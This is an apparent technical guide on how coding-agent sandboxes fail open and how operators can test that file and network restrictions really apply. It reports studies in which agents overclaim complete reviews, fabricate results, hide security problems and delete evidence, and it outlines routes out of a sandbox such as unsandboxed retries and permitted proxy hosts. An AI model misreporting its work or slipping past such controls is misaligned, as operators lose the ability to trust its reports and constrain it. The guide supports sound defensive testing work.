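| Machine | Result of switching the sandbox on |
|---|---|
| Mac | It works without extra software |
| Linux without bubblewrap or socat | It can't start |
| Ubuntu 24.04 or later | The default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating namespaces until an administrator adds an exception |
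| Container without special privileges | Sandboxed commands fail, unless the operator chooses a considerably weaker mode |
| Windows | There is no sandbox, except inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows |

If Ines shares her settings through the project and tests them on her Mac, she learns little about how they behave on Tomás's Ubuntu laptop or in the container that runs her overnight jobs.

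A sandbox can also start with part of its protection missing. According to its guide, *Configuration*, the open-source tool agent-sandbox tries to use bubblewrap, then Firejail, then Landlock. Landlock is a kernel feature that restricts file access without giving the process its own view of the file system. On a machine that has only Landlock, the tool accepts the setting for a private temporary folder, but the agent still uses the shared one. The tool also can't hide a single file inside a folder that the agent may read. An operator who needs these protections can require bubblewrap, so that the tool fails if bubblewrap is unavailable.

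### GitLab Duo's fallback

GitLab is a platform for storing, testing and releasing software. Its Duo Agent Platform runs agent jobs, called flows, on runners, the machines that do a project's automated work. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the platform wraps these flows in Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT), the open-source package on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. The sandbox applies only under these conditions:

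- The container image for the job includes SRT.
- The session runs on a runner.
- The job can create the user and mount namespaces that SRT needs.

GitLab's default image has included SRT since release 0.0.6. A project that uses its own image has to install SRT and its dependencies. Even with the right image, the sandbox can't start if the job lacks the necessary privileges on the runner.

When a job starts, a script looks for the `srt` command, writes a policy file and tests whether SRT can create a sandbox. If it can, the sandbox by default lets the flow reach only the local machine, the computer hosting the container, the GitLab site itself and the service that coordinates Duo's work. It also blocks access to SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines.

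If the test fails, the flow runs anyway, and the job log shows a warning that ends "running command directly without sandbox". The flow can then connect to anything the runner can reach. Any lists of allowed and blocked domains that an administrator has set have no effect, because SRT was supposed to enforce them.

GitLab uses the fallback so that flows keep working while the warning alerts people to the problem. But the warning appears in the log of a job that may well succeed, and people have less reason to read the logs of successful jobs than of failed ones. The administrator who wrote the domain lists may never open a project's job logs. GitLab acknowledges in a blog post about verifying sandbox rules that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected."

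GitLab made the sandbox generally available in version 18.8 but didn't add an option to stop unprotected flows until 19.6. The option is a checkbox labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". Once an administrator or the owner of a top-level group selects it, a job that can't create the sandbox fails with an error. The requirement applies to every project in the group, and a project's configuration file can't override it.

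This option handles accidents well, such as an image that lacks SRT or a runner with too few privileges. It can't guarantee isolation in a project that uses a custom image or a `setup_script`, a list of commands that run before the flow. The check looks for a command named `srt`, and GitLab points out that such a project controls which `srt` command runs. The option therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that no one can tamper with a mechanism that restricts them.

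The setup script runs outside the sandbox even when the sandbox starts correctly. According to GitLab's security guidance, the script can access the tokens of whoever triggered the flow, who may not be the person who wrote the script. GitLab reads the project's configuration file only from the default branch, so changes take effect only once merged. An organisation that relies on the option should review changes to that file carefully.

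For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting outbound traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or with a network policy in Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Because these restrictions are outside the job, they don't depend on what its image contains, so they would also help with custom images. They wouldn't replace the sandbox's limits on files.

### How other agents handle the same failure

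According to Cognition's documentation, the command-line version of its coding agent, Devin, refuses to start if it can't set up the sandbox, whether the user requested the sandbox with the `--sandbox` flag or the team's administrator required it. On Linux, the program gives installation instructions if bubblewrap or socat is missing. It also refuses to start if a permission rule contains a path that it can't resolve.

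Devin has no sandbox on Windows. If an administrator sets the sandbox to "Required", Windows users can't run Devin until it supports sandboxing there or the administrator changes the setting back to "Optional". The documentation therefore advises preparing every machine first. An administrator who skips that step may end up lifting the requirement for everyone because of a few Windows users.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported. In May 2026, Anthropic's guide said that Claude Code shows a warning when this happens, but the corresponding sentence in the October version doesn't mention one. The behavior may not have changed, but operators can't rely on seeing a warning. If they set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`, Claude Code exits at startup instead of running without the sandbox.

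That setting doesn't cover a command that fails after the sandbox has started. The model may then request to rerun the command outside the sandbox, since some legitimate tools don't work inside it. The permission mode determines what happens to that request, as it does for a command not on the list of allowed tools.

An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Suppose Ines allowed `npm test` because she expected it to run inside the sandbox. If it fails there, Claude Code can run it again with her full access and without asking her. She can prevent this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. She needs both settings:

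```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

If the operator sets only `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code can still retry a command outside a working sandbox. Setting only `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` still lets it start without a sandbox. Even with both settings, commands the operator has listed under `excludedCommands` run outside the sandbox. The Linux sandbox also has a filter that blocks certain connections between programs on the same machine, but Claude Code treats it as optional. If the filter is missing, the sandbox still starts, and the `/sandbox` panel shows that the filter is missing.

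Codex checks whether the platform can enforce the selected policy. OpenAI states that on macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the policy. On Linux, a restricted container may force Codex to use a compatibility mechanism, and it refuses policies that the mechanism doesn't support. On Windows, the weaker of two sandbox types can't enforce every combination of read and write exceptions, so Codex refuses the unsupported combinations.

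Codex still falls back to the weaker Windows sandbox, which also has weaker network isolation. Operators therefore need to know which sandbox is applying a policy, as well as whether Codex accepted it.

### Cursor's cached answer

A harness can also incorrectly determine whether a sandbox is available. In April 2026, a user of Cursor's command-line agent on Ubuntu 24.04 reported such a case in *Headless agent -p ignores sandbox.json and generates helper policy with disableTmpWrite:false*. The agent was running in headless mode, in which a script supplies the request and nobody answers prompts. The project's `sandbox.json` file prohibited writing to the shared temporary folder, but the policy that Cursor passed to its sandbox program allowed it.

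Cursor couldn't reproduce the problem with the same version. In its test, the agent could write to the folder only when the file was absent. The user then tried a newer build, which stopped with an error message that the sandbox wasn't available on the system. But Cursor's separate command for running something in the sandbox worked on the same machine.

The user traced the error to a check for sandbox support. Cursor had stored a negative result too early, and headless mode kept using it. After the user patched the installed program, headless mode applied `sandbox.json`.

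Cursor replied that the findings matched a known bug. The sandbox depends on a feature flag, a switch that controls whether a user can access a feature. The program stores the flag's value for 24 hours. When that value expires, or on a new installation, the program can mark itself ready before it has a new value. A machine can therefore support the sandbox one day and appear not to support it the next, even though nobody has changed its kernel, helper programs or settings.

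The explanation fits the error in the newer build better than it fits the original report. The sandbox didn't start in the newer build, but in the original case it ran with the wrong policy. The thread doesn't establish that both problems had the same cause. The newer build's behaviour was safer in one respect, because the user could see from the error that something was wrong.

### Missing and malformed policies

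Harness developers face a similar choice when the sandbox is available but the policy isn't. If the administrator's policy file is missing, Agent-sandbox uses its defaults and the user's own settings. If the file exists but contains a syntax error or an invalid list of permitted project folders, Agent-sandbox does not start.

It is sensible to treat a missing policy file differently from a malformed one. Most people who install such a tool have no administrator writing policies for them, so a missing file usually means that nobody wrote one, and refusing to start would lock those users out. A malformed file means that someone tried to set a policy but the program can't read it. If the program used its defaults, it might allow exactly what the administrator meant to prohibit.

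A policy file can also be missing because a deployment failed or a network drive didn't connect. If the program only looks for the file, it can't distinguish these failures from an ordinary installation that has no policy. An operator who needs the policy has to record that requirement somewhere else, such as in the script that starts the agent. The script can check for the file and stop if it isn't there.

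Strict defaults make a missing policy less dangerous. If a Codex permission profile has no file rules, or an empty table of them, Codex keeps file access restricted and displays a warning at startup. The agent then probably can't do its work, so the operator will notice the mistake.

Protection can also fail for a single file. Claude Code can replace a password in a file with a placeholder before sandboxed commands read it. The operator writes a pattern to locate the password. If the pattern matches nothing on Linux, Claude Code by default lets commands read the real file. Anthropic says this default suits credentials that may legitimately be absent. But the pattern may also have missed a password that is there, so Anthropic offers a `deny` option that blocks the file. If the file is too large to mask safely, Claude Code blocks it automatically.

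### When to stop and when to carry on

The main argument for failing open is that a sandbox fault shouldn't stop everyone's work. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) records a fault of this kind in June, when flows in new or uncustomised projects couldn't start with sandboxing active because a change to the default configuration conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy. The fallback didn't help because the sandbox was available. Stopping flows whenever the sandbox is unavailable would cause more interruptions like this.

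Agent-sandbox gives a similar reason for its default. Its network filter often doesn't work on Linux kernels older than version 5.7, and if the filter always failed closed, the tool would be unusable on those machines. Users might then run their agents with no sandbox at all and lose the file restrictions too. That is plausible, but neither GitLab nor agent-sandbox provides figures on how many users would drop the protection entirely.

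The argument for failing closed is stronger when the possible loss is large, especially since a missing helper program stays missing until someone installs it. Suppose a stopped overnight job costs Ines €40 in lost time, and a leak of her customer records would cost €50,000. For a single night, stopping is cheaper if the chance of a leak without the sandbox is above 1 in 1,250. If she wouldn't notice the missing sandbox for 60 nights, but could fix it the morning after a stopped job, stopping is cheaper if the nightly chance is above roughly 1 in 75,000.

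Operators may also have relaxed other restrictions because they trusted the sandbox. Claude Code's automatic approval covers only commands that actually run inside the sandbox, so the prompts should return if the sandbox doesn't start. But if Ines has written broad allow rules on the assumption that the sandbox would contain the commands, those rules still apply, and the commands they allow run with neither a sandbox nor a prompt.

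A reasonable compromise is to fail open for preferences and fail closed for restrictions that the operator has marked as required. GitLab's checkbox and Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` let operators mark the whole sandbox as required. The choice can also apply to a single check. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a tool that makes Cursor run a security scan before each shell command. The tool sets `failClosed: true` for the scan, so the command is blocked if the scan fails to run.

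Harnesses still need a default for operators who haven't marked anything. Devin's approach seems right for a person who types `--sandbox`, because they have explicitly asked for a sandbox. GitLab has a better case for failing open when it applies its sandbox to people who never asked for one. That case is weaker once an administrator has listed domains to block, because the administrator has then asked for protection too.

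A tool can sometimes keep a restriction in force without stopping the agent. With agent-sandbox's `stricter` fallback setting, if the network filter can't start, the tool tries a more restrictive proxy. If that fails too, it cuts off the network, and it refuses to start only if it can't do that either. Even without a network, Ines's overnight agent could still edit code and run any tests that don't need a connection. By default, though, if the filter can't start, the tool displays a warning and gives the agent unrestricted network access.

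## What counts as evidence that a restriction is in force

An observation is evidence that a restriction is in force only to the extent that an operator would expect to see something different without the restriction. For example, if a sandbox fails to start overnight, its settings file stays the same, so reading the file won't reveal the failure.

The table applies this test to her rule against reading `secrets`, starting with the weakest evidence. A probe is a harmless attempt at the forbidden action, and a positive control is the same attempt with the restriction turned off.

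| Evidence | What it can rule out | A fault that would leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement that it can't read `secrets` | Nothing reliably | The prompt describes a sandbox that never started |
| The text of the settings file | Nobody wrote the rule | The harness never loaded the file |
| A display of the effective configuration | The file didn't load, or another source overrode it | The rule loaded, but no check uses it |
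| A logged denial | The harness never refuses anything | A different rule caused the denial |
| A blocked probe | The agent can read the file by this route today | The file was missing, so the read would have failed anyway |
| A blocked probe with a positive control | Something other than the restriction blocked the probe | Another route to the file is open |
| A record kept outside the agent, during the probes | A read by any route that the record covers | The agent used a route that the record doesn't cover |

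The order is only a rough guide, because a probe tests one route while a careful reading of the rules can cover many. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a coding agent that worked on simulation software but had to stay out of some of the software's files. Roy listed fifteen routes to those files and classified most of them by reasoning from the rules and the vendor's documentation. Roy had seen only two of the routes blocked in practice and didn't probe the other thirteen, partly because a failed attempt would be evidence about only "one spelling of one command".

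Reading the documentation showed that five of the fifteen routes fall outside both the permission rules and the sandbox. The two blocked probes could not have shown this. But documentation describes what a mechanism should do when it is running, and Kimi's deny rules also looked sound on paper. Operators need to read the documentation to find the routes, and to run probes to check whether the mechanism works.

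The most direct evidence of whether one setting has overridden another is a display that shows the source of each value. Claude Code's `/permissions` dialog does this for rules. According to *Codex CLI Diagnostic Toolkit* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's `/debug-config` command prints each key's effective value and the configuration layer that set it.

### What agents report about themselves

If the sandbox failed to start but the prompt still described it, the agent could keep telling Ines that it can't read `secrets`, because it may only be repeating the prompt. The review *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models seem to infer their own states from patterns of behaviour, without real access to the system they run on.

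Models also make mistakes about which tools they have. In one test in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a user asks for a tool that doesn't exist in the environment. An answer counts as a hallucination if the model claims that the tool exists or tries to call it. According to the paper's subtitle, enhancing a model's reasoning "amplifies" such errors. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists calls to nonexistent tools, or with invented arguments, among the most frequently reported tool-calling failures in production.

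A model's correct answer about a restriction may still be a poor guide to what the agent will do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved through an environment with walls. In the three cases examined where an agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that the chosen direction was blocked. This is a very small sample, but it shows that an agent can act against a constraint that the model reports correctly.

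An agent may also follow a restriction that it fails to report. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model to avoid five ingredients in recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. But when asked what it would avoid, it named fewer of the five than before training, an average of 0.16 or 0.07 depending on the training method, down from 0.48. The model could still predict fairly well which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, so the problem was with listing its constraints on request. An agent's failure to mention a restriction is therefore weak evidence that the restriction is missing.

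Ines might instead ask the agent to test its own limits and report back, but she would be relying on its account of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured such accounts more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks and asked them to report how they had scoped each review. Eight of the models ran in their makers' own command-line programs. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

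By that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. A language model classified the reports, so the exact shares depend on its classifications, but the count of unread files comes from the recorded tool calls. If Ines asks for 20 probes and gets a report of 20 blocks, she should check for 20 recorded tool calls.

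The agent may also make up a result when something prevents it from running the probe. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models in environments with obstacles such as unavailable information sources. The agents typically concealed the failure by guessing results, simulating them or fabricating files. Instructions in the prompt reduced this only slightly.

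None of these experiments compared an agent's account of its permissions with the rules its harness was applying, so they don't show how often such accounts are wrong. Operators don't need that error rate if the harness can display the rules directly.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the harness

Suppose Ines asks the agent to read `secrets/db.txt` and it replies, "I shouldn't open that file." The model declined without making a tool call, so the harness had nothing to check against her rule. She might have got the same reply without the rule, and rewording the request or changing models might have changed it.

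An agent may describe a refusal and a block in the same words, so an operator has to check the record of tool calls to find out which occurred. Claude Code can export a `tool_decision` event for each permission decision. According to Anthropic, the event's fields include whether the call was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from the configuration, a hook or the user. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex event of the same name that separates decisions by configuration from decisions by the user.

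The table shows what Ines should expect to find in Claude Code in each case.

| What stopped the read | Tool call | Permission decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | None | None | A reply in text |
| A deny rule matched the call | Yes | Reject, from configuration | The harness doesn't run the call |
| Ines clicked "No" | Yes | Reject, from the user | The harness doesn't run the call |
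| The sandbox blocked a command | Yes | Accept | The command starts, then gets an error from the operating system |
| A deny rule removed the whole tool | None | None | The model works without the tool |

In the sandbox case, the restriction can be working even when the log shows "accept", because the harness allowed the command to start and the operating system then blocked access to the file. Claude Code's optional traces help because they record the wait for permission separately from the tool's execution.

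A rule that removes a tool, as in the last row, is stronger than one that blocks particular calls, but it leaves no denial. From the record of calls alone, Ines can't tell whether the rule removed the tool or the model declined to use it. She would have to check the list of tools that the harness sends to the model.

### Logged denials

A denial in the log shows that the harness refused a call, but the restriction the operator is checking may not be the reason. Roy collected 64 denials from seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and the harness refused the whole chain because one command matched a rule. If a chain contains both a read of `secrets` and a forbidden deletion, the deletion alone may have caused the refusal.

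Roy classified only four of the 64 denials as concerning a protected file, though the classification method may have missed some. Most of the rest came from limits on where the agent could work and from a rule against destructive commands. Treating all 64 as evidence that the protected files were safe would therefore have been badly misleading. The search also matched only the message for refused commands, so it couldn't have found any refusals by the file-reading tool.

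A log can also record a rejection of an action that has already happened. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all five, the pause held one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead, so a person could reject an action that had already taken place. Khan also offers a tool to fix this, but the tests don't depend on it.

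An empty log is weaker evidence still. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, a project's settings can switch off the export of Claude Code's logs unless a higher-ranked source sets that option. If a script supplies the login details for an organisation's log server and the script fails, the server receives nothing from the session. In either case, the log would be empty even if the agent had made many forbidden reads.

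### Why a blocked probe needs a control

If Ines's test read of `secrets/db.txt` fails, the cause may be her rule, a misspelt file name, the operating-system account's permissions or the model not attempting the read. If the same read succeeds with the rule off and nothing else changed, the file exists and the agent can read it by that method.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Ines starts out 90 per cent confident that the rule is in force on the route she is testing. If it is, she will see a block with probability 0.99, which allows for the odd mistake in running or reading the test. Without a control, suppose the probe would fail half the time even if the rule did nothing. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after seeing a block should be:

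(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.947

The probe has raised her confidence from 90 to about 95 per cent, which is a small return for the effort. If a positive control reduces the chance of an unrelated failure from 0.50 to 0.02, the result is:

(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.02) ≈ 0.998

In the first case, about 1 block in 19 would be misleading. In the second, it would be about 1 in 450.

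The figure of one half is plausible, since six of the twelve attacks on Kimi failed under deny rules that had never loaded. Each of those attacks had already worked without the rules, which was a kind of positive control. One success with the restriction off is therefore not a sufficient control if the model may attempt the action on one run and not on the next. To use the figure of 0.02, Ines needs a probe that works at least 98 per cent of the time when nothing blocks it.

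An operator can get better evidence that a restriction is in force by taking the model out of the test. Khan did this with small programs that called the frameworks' controls directly, and varied only the control under test. Khan also defined beforehand what would count as a violation, so each test had a yes-or-no result.

The calculation applies only to the tested route. Suppose instead that, of 1,000 setups like Ines's, 900 block every route to `secrets`, 60 block the file-reading tool but leave another route open, and 40 block nothing. A perfect probe of the file-reading tool rules out only the last 40. Of the 960 that remain, 900 block every route, so even with better controls, testing that tool alone can't raise her confidence that the restriction is fully in force above about 94 per cent.

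Roy found a gap of this kind in a list of deny rules that had been in use for weeks. The rules covered a directory and a single file, but fifteen commands were denied only for the directory. A probe of the directory with any of those commands could have been blocked, with a perfect positive control, even though the rules did not block that command on the file.

### What repetition adds

Some restrictions don't behave the same way every time. The classifier in auto mode may catch a command on one run and miss it on the next, and a check that runs at the same time as the action may finish too late to block it on some runs. Repeating a probe lets operators estimate an upper bound on how often such failures occur.

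If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If a restriction blocks all 30 probes in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 blocked probes the limit falls to about 1 per cent. With only one it is 95 per cent, so a single blocked probe is almost no evidence that a variable check is reliable. The same formula applies to controls, which run the probe with the restriction off. Ines would need 149 successes in a row to establish by repetition alone that the probe works at least 98 per cent of the time. She can reasonably accept far fewer for a simple file read with no model involved, because she has no reason to expect the result to vary.

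The trials also have to be independent. Cursor's command-line agent stored the result of its sandbox availability check for 24 hours, so 30 probes in one afternoon could all have depended on the same stored result. Ines would learn more from a few probes on different days, or after restarts, than from many in a row.

Repeating a test on one route doesn't show whether a restriction holds on another. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates a program that checks shell commands before an agent runs them. The checker caught all 1,986 commands that named a nonexistent program, with a 95 per cent interval of 99.8 to 100 per cent for the detection rate. But it missed 8.4 per cent of another 1,986 commands, which had invalid options.

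In Khan's tests with live models, an action slipped past an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Whether this happened depended entirely on the model, because the framework let one action through whenever a model requested the actions in parallel. On a separate benchmark of more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. An operator could have repeated tasks like those hundreds of times and calculated a reassuringly low upper limit on the failure rate, even though the framework failed every time a model made parallel requests.

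### Records kept outside the agent

A record of every program that opens a file in `secrets` includes reads by routes Ines didn't think of. If the test suite reads the password, that read is in the record regardless of what the agent reports or which rules the harness applied.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's own account can omit security problems. In 90 trials with 15 models, the researchers placed a file in the agent's workspace that could run unwanted code during an ordinary data task. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded changes to files, and the researchers compared its record with the agent's commands. The code ran in 62 trials. In 49 of those, the agent's final report didn't mention the security issue, and in three it denied that the code had run, once after 19 executions.

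Inspecting the workspace afterwards wasn't fully reliable either. The unwanted code left a marker file each time it ran, but in 10 of the 62 trials the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker. In one of the other trials, the agent wrote its own report to the marker's location, so a check of only the final state would have counted an execution that never happened.

Having a second model read the transcript is not equivalent to checking the system itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success when the system's state contradicted them, and found that model judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the task was complete. On one benchmark, the rate of such false claims was 3 per cent in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44 to 52 per cent elsewhere. The tasks may have differed in other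 ways, so verification may not account for the whole gap.

An outside record is much more useful when Ines combines it with probes. The record should contain a successful read during the positive control, which confirms that it is working, and none during the probe with the rule on. Without the control, she couldn't tell whether an empty record meant that the rule was effective, or that the record had stopped or was logging the wrong events. The monitor in Yang's experiment, for example, recorded when programs created, changed, deleted or renamed files, but not when they read them, so it would have missed every breach of Ines's rule.

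## How to test a restriction before relying on it

Ines wants two restrictions on her overnight job. The agent may connect only to `packages.example.com`, the server that supplies her shop's software packages, and it may not read anything in `secrets`. She can test both in six steps, without risking real data, by using a copy of the project with only dummy files in `secrets`.

1. State the forbidden action as an effect. "No tool or program that the agent uses can obtain the contents of a file in `secrets`" is something she can test, and "the deny rule is on" is not. She should also decide now whether an approval prompt counts as a pass.
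2. List the routes to that effect, such as the file tools, shell commands, programs that commands start, subagents and MCP servers.
3. Read the effective configuration from the running program, after launching it the way the real job will.
4. Run each probe with the restriction on, then with it off, and change nothing else.
5. Find out which component refused.
6. Save the raw output with the date, the versions of the harness and operating system, the launch command and a copy of the settings.

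Listing the routes by which a forbidden setting could get in is the easiest step to get wrong. The example policy in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* guide checks three kinds of container, including those that run briefly before the main one, because a forbidden setting could be in any of them. The guide suggests verifying the policy by creating one sandbox that complies and one that doesn't. An operator who put the forbidden setting only in the main container would test only one of the three routes.

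Network restrictions handle different protocols separately. Docker's sandbox, for example, runs an agent in a small virtual machine. According to Docker's *Local policy*, an operator can allow SSH and other non-web TCP connections to a particular address and port, but the sandbox always blocks UDP and ICMP. The usual `ping` command relies on ICMP, so it would fail even under the "Open" preset, which allows all other traffic. An operator who tested a strict policy with `ping` would see a block that the policy didn't cause. Running the same test with the policy off would reveal the mistake, because `ping` would still fail.

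Docker's sandbox also has commands for checking the configuration and finding what blocked a request. In Collabnix's *network demo*, a workshop exercise, `sbx policy ls` shows where each rule came from and marks local defaults as inactive when an organisation's policy replaces them. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* directs users to `sbx policy log`, which shows what the sandbox blocked and why.

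For the reading probes, Ines can put a different random string in each dummy file. If a string turns up in any output, she knows that a read succeeded and which probe caused it. Wang and colleagues used marked strings in a similar way to trace text from a malicious skill into the commands an agent ran. They treated the call and its effect as separate findings. In one test, the log showed the agent issuing a harmless command, and a marker file written by that command confirmed that it had run.

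To confirm that a read was blocked, Ines needs the same two kinds of evidence. The record should show that the model attempted the read, and the string should be missing from everything that came back. Without a recorded attempt, the string may be missing only because the model never tried to read it. A logged refusal alone isn't enough, because some harnesses log a rejection after the action has happened.

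### Running commands in the sandbox directly

A sandbox restricts any program inside it, so an operator can test it without a model. The blog post *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (May 2026) describes the `codex sandbox` subcommand, which runs a shell command under the same operating-system mechanism that Codex applies to the agent's commands. Because the operator runs the command directly, the test can be repeatable, and there is no doubt about whether the command was attempted. Codex's syntax changes between versions, so operators should check `codex sandbox --help` first.

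They also need to know what the sandbox is supposed to allow. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the built-in `:workspace` profile blocks network access and lets commands write in the project, apart from folders such as `.git` and `.codex`. But it lets them read nearly anything the user's account can read, because compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine. A probe that tries to read Ines's dummy file should therefore succeed. If she had assumed that a sandbox protects secrets by default, she would learn otherwise without exposing a real secret.

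Another subcommand, `codex execpolicy check`, tests a command against Codex's command rules without running it. It can quickly catch a badly written pattern, but it can't show that a session has loaded the rules. Kimi's deny rules, for example, were valid but had no effect because no code passed them to the component that checked calls.

Similarly, a sandbox may work when tested directly and still not start for the agent, as happened with Cursor's headless mode. So Ines should repeat at least one sandbox probe through the agent, with the agent launched the same way her overnight job will launch it.

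*Verify the sandbox*, a guide from a community project that runs Claude Code inside bubblewrap, avoids this gap by examining the live process. It has 18 checks, one for each defence, followed by ten harder probes that run only if all 18 pass. That order makes sense because the later probes reveal little about a sandbox that never started. The user starts the checks with a command in a Claude session, and the model follows a written specification and prints a summary table. Operators should compare that table with the recorded output of the commands, because models sometimes report checks they didn't run.

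### Replacing the model with a script

Harness rules apply only to tool calls, so a test has to make one. A real model may not make the call, or may word it differently each time. Turning a restriction off can also change the model's behaviour, because some harnesses describe the current restrictions in the prompt. The model might then attempt the restricted call only when the restriction is off, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the restriction works.

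A scripted stand-in avoids these problems. It is a small program that receives the harness's requests in place of the model and returns prepared answers. Testing the rule on `secrets` takes two exchanges:

1. The harness sends the prompt and the list of tools. The stand-in saves both and returns a call to the file-reading tool with the path of the dummy file.
2. The harness permits or refuses the call and sends the result. The stand-in saves that too, and returns a short final answer so that the session ends.

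The saved result is what a model would have received, either the random string or a refusal. The saved tool list also shows whether the harness removed a tool.

Some libraries for building agents include stand-in models for testing. Pydantic AI has `FunctionModel`, which calls a function the developer writes and treats its return value as the model's answer. LangChain has `GenericFakeChatModel`, which returns prepared messages in order. For a finished product, the operator has to write the stand-in and make it imitate the real service's format, which takes some programming. Claude Code and Codex can both send model requests to an address the operator chooses, a feature meant for gateways, so the operator can direct those requests to the stand-in.

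A stand-in model can't test decisions that depend on a model's judgement, such as the classifier's in auto mode. Using one may also change the session in ways that affect the result. For example, whether a mod can override a deny rule depends partly on how the session logs in, so a stand-in session with different credentials from the real job may follow different rules. A final probe with the real model and login covers both cases.

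### Ines's two restrictions as ten probes

For the overnight job, Ines denies `Read(./secrets/**)` and turns on Claude Code's sandbox. She permits only the domain `packages.example.com`, requires that the sandbox start, and forbids retries outside it. She also denies the page-fetching tool and the one MCP server that can read her disk. The job runs in `dontAsk` mode, so Claude Code should refuse anything it would otherwise ask about.

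With all these restrictions off, every probe in the table should succeed.

| Probe | Expected result with the restrictions on | Likely meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| The file tool opens a dummy file in `secrets` | The deny rule refuses the call | The rule didn't load, or it points at another folder |
| A shell command prints a dummy file by name | The deny rule refuses the call | Claude Code doesn't recognise that command as a file read, and the sandbox isn't blocking it either |
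| A test script opens a dummy file | The script starts, then gets an operating-system error | The sandbox isn't running, or its rules omit the folder |
| A subagent's file tool opens a dummy file | The deny rule refuses the call | The subagent has different permissions |
| The MCP server opens a dummy file | The tool isn't available | The denial names the wrong server |
| The file tool opens `README.md` | It succeeds | The file tool is broken, or a rule is too broad |
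| A command downloads from `packages.example.com` | It succeeds | The list of domains is wrong, or the network is down |
| A command downloads from `example.org` | The sandbox's proxy refuses | The sandbox isn't running, or another source has added the domain |
| The page-fetching tool requests `example.org` | The tool isn't available | The deny rule didn't load |
| A command opens a non-web connection to a test server that Ines runs | The sandbox blocks it | The sandbox filters only web traffic |

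The results are more informative together than any single row is. If Claude Code refuses the file tool and the shell command, but the test script prints its random string and `example.org` responds, the deny rule works and the sandbox is probably not running. If the script reads the file but `example.org` stays blocked, the sandbox is running but its restrictions don't include the path to `secrets`. If both downloads fail, the network may be down, so the failed request to `example.org` doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* also pairs an approved destination with an unrelated one.

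The expected results depend on the permission mode. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the user when a sandboxed command needs a host that isn't on the list. In auto mode, the agent can name the host for a single command, and the classifier reviews the request. So the same settings block all other hosts in one mode but only unapproved hosts in another, and Ines has to write down which behavior she is testing.

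An approval can also change the result later. If Ines clicks "don't ask again" when the agent wants to fetch a page, Claude Code saves an allow rule for that domain, which also adds the domain to the sandbox's permitted list. Shell commands could then connect to that site too. This can't happen while she denies the page-fetching tool altogether, but it could in a project where she doesn't.

An agent could also get out of the sandbox through the permitted host. Aident points out that a proxy that accepts any address would allow this, and GitLab makes a similar point about every service on an allowlist, since an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. All ten probes could pass even if `packages.example.com` forwarded requests anywhere, so Ines would have to ask its administrator or read its documentation to find out what it forwards.

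The probes also miss delayed effects. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a software package installed in the project. The sandbox may permit this, and the user's editor may later run the altered package outside the sandbox. To cover such cases, Ines would need to list the project files that other programs run automatically and probe whether the agent can write to them.

### GitLab's self-reporting flow

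GitLab has published a test of this kind for its Duo flows. The test is itself a flow that prints evidence about its sandbox. Most of the expected results follow from GitLab's documented defaults. A flow should be able to reach the GitLab site but not an unlisted public site. It should be able to write to its working directory and `/tmp` but not read the folder that holds SSH keys.

Printing the probe results in the job log lets a later reader see in one place what the probes did and whether the sandbox was active when they ran. The log also contains a warning if the sandbox couldn't start.

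A probe has to run inside the sandbox to test it. GitLab runs `setup_script` outside the sandbox, so a connection test placed there would succeed even if the sandbox were working. The operator also has to merge a configuration change before testing it. Otherwise the test would run under the old policy, and the operator could mistake a pass for evidence that the new one works.

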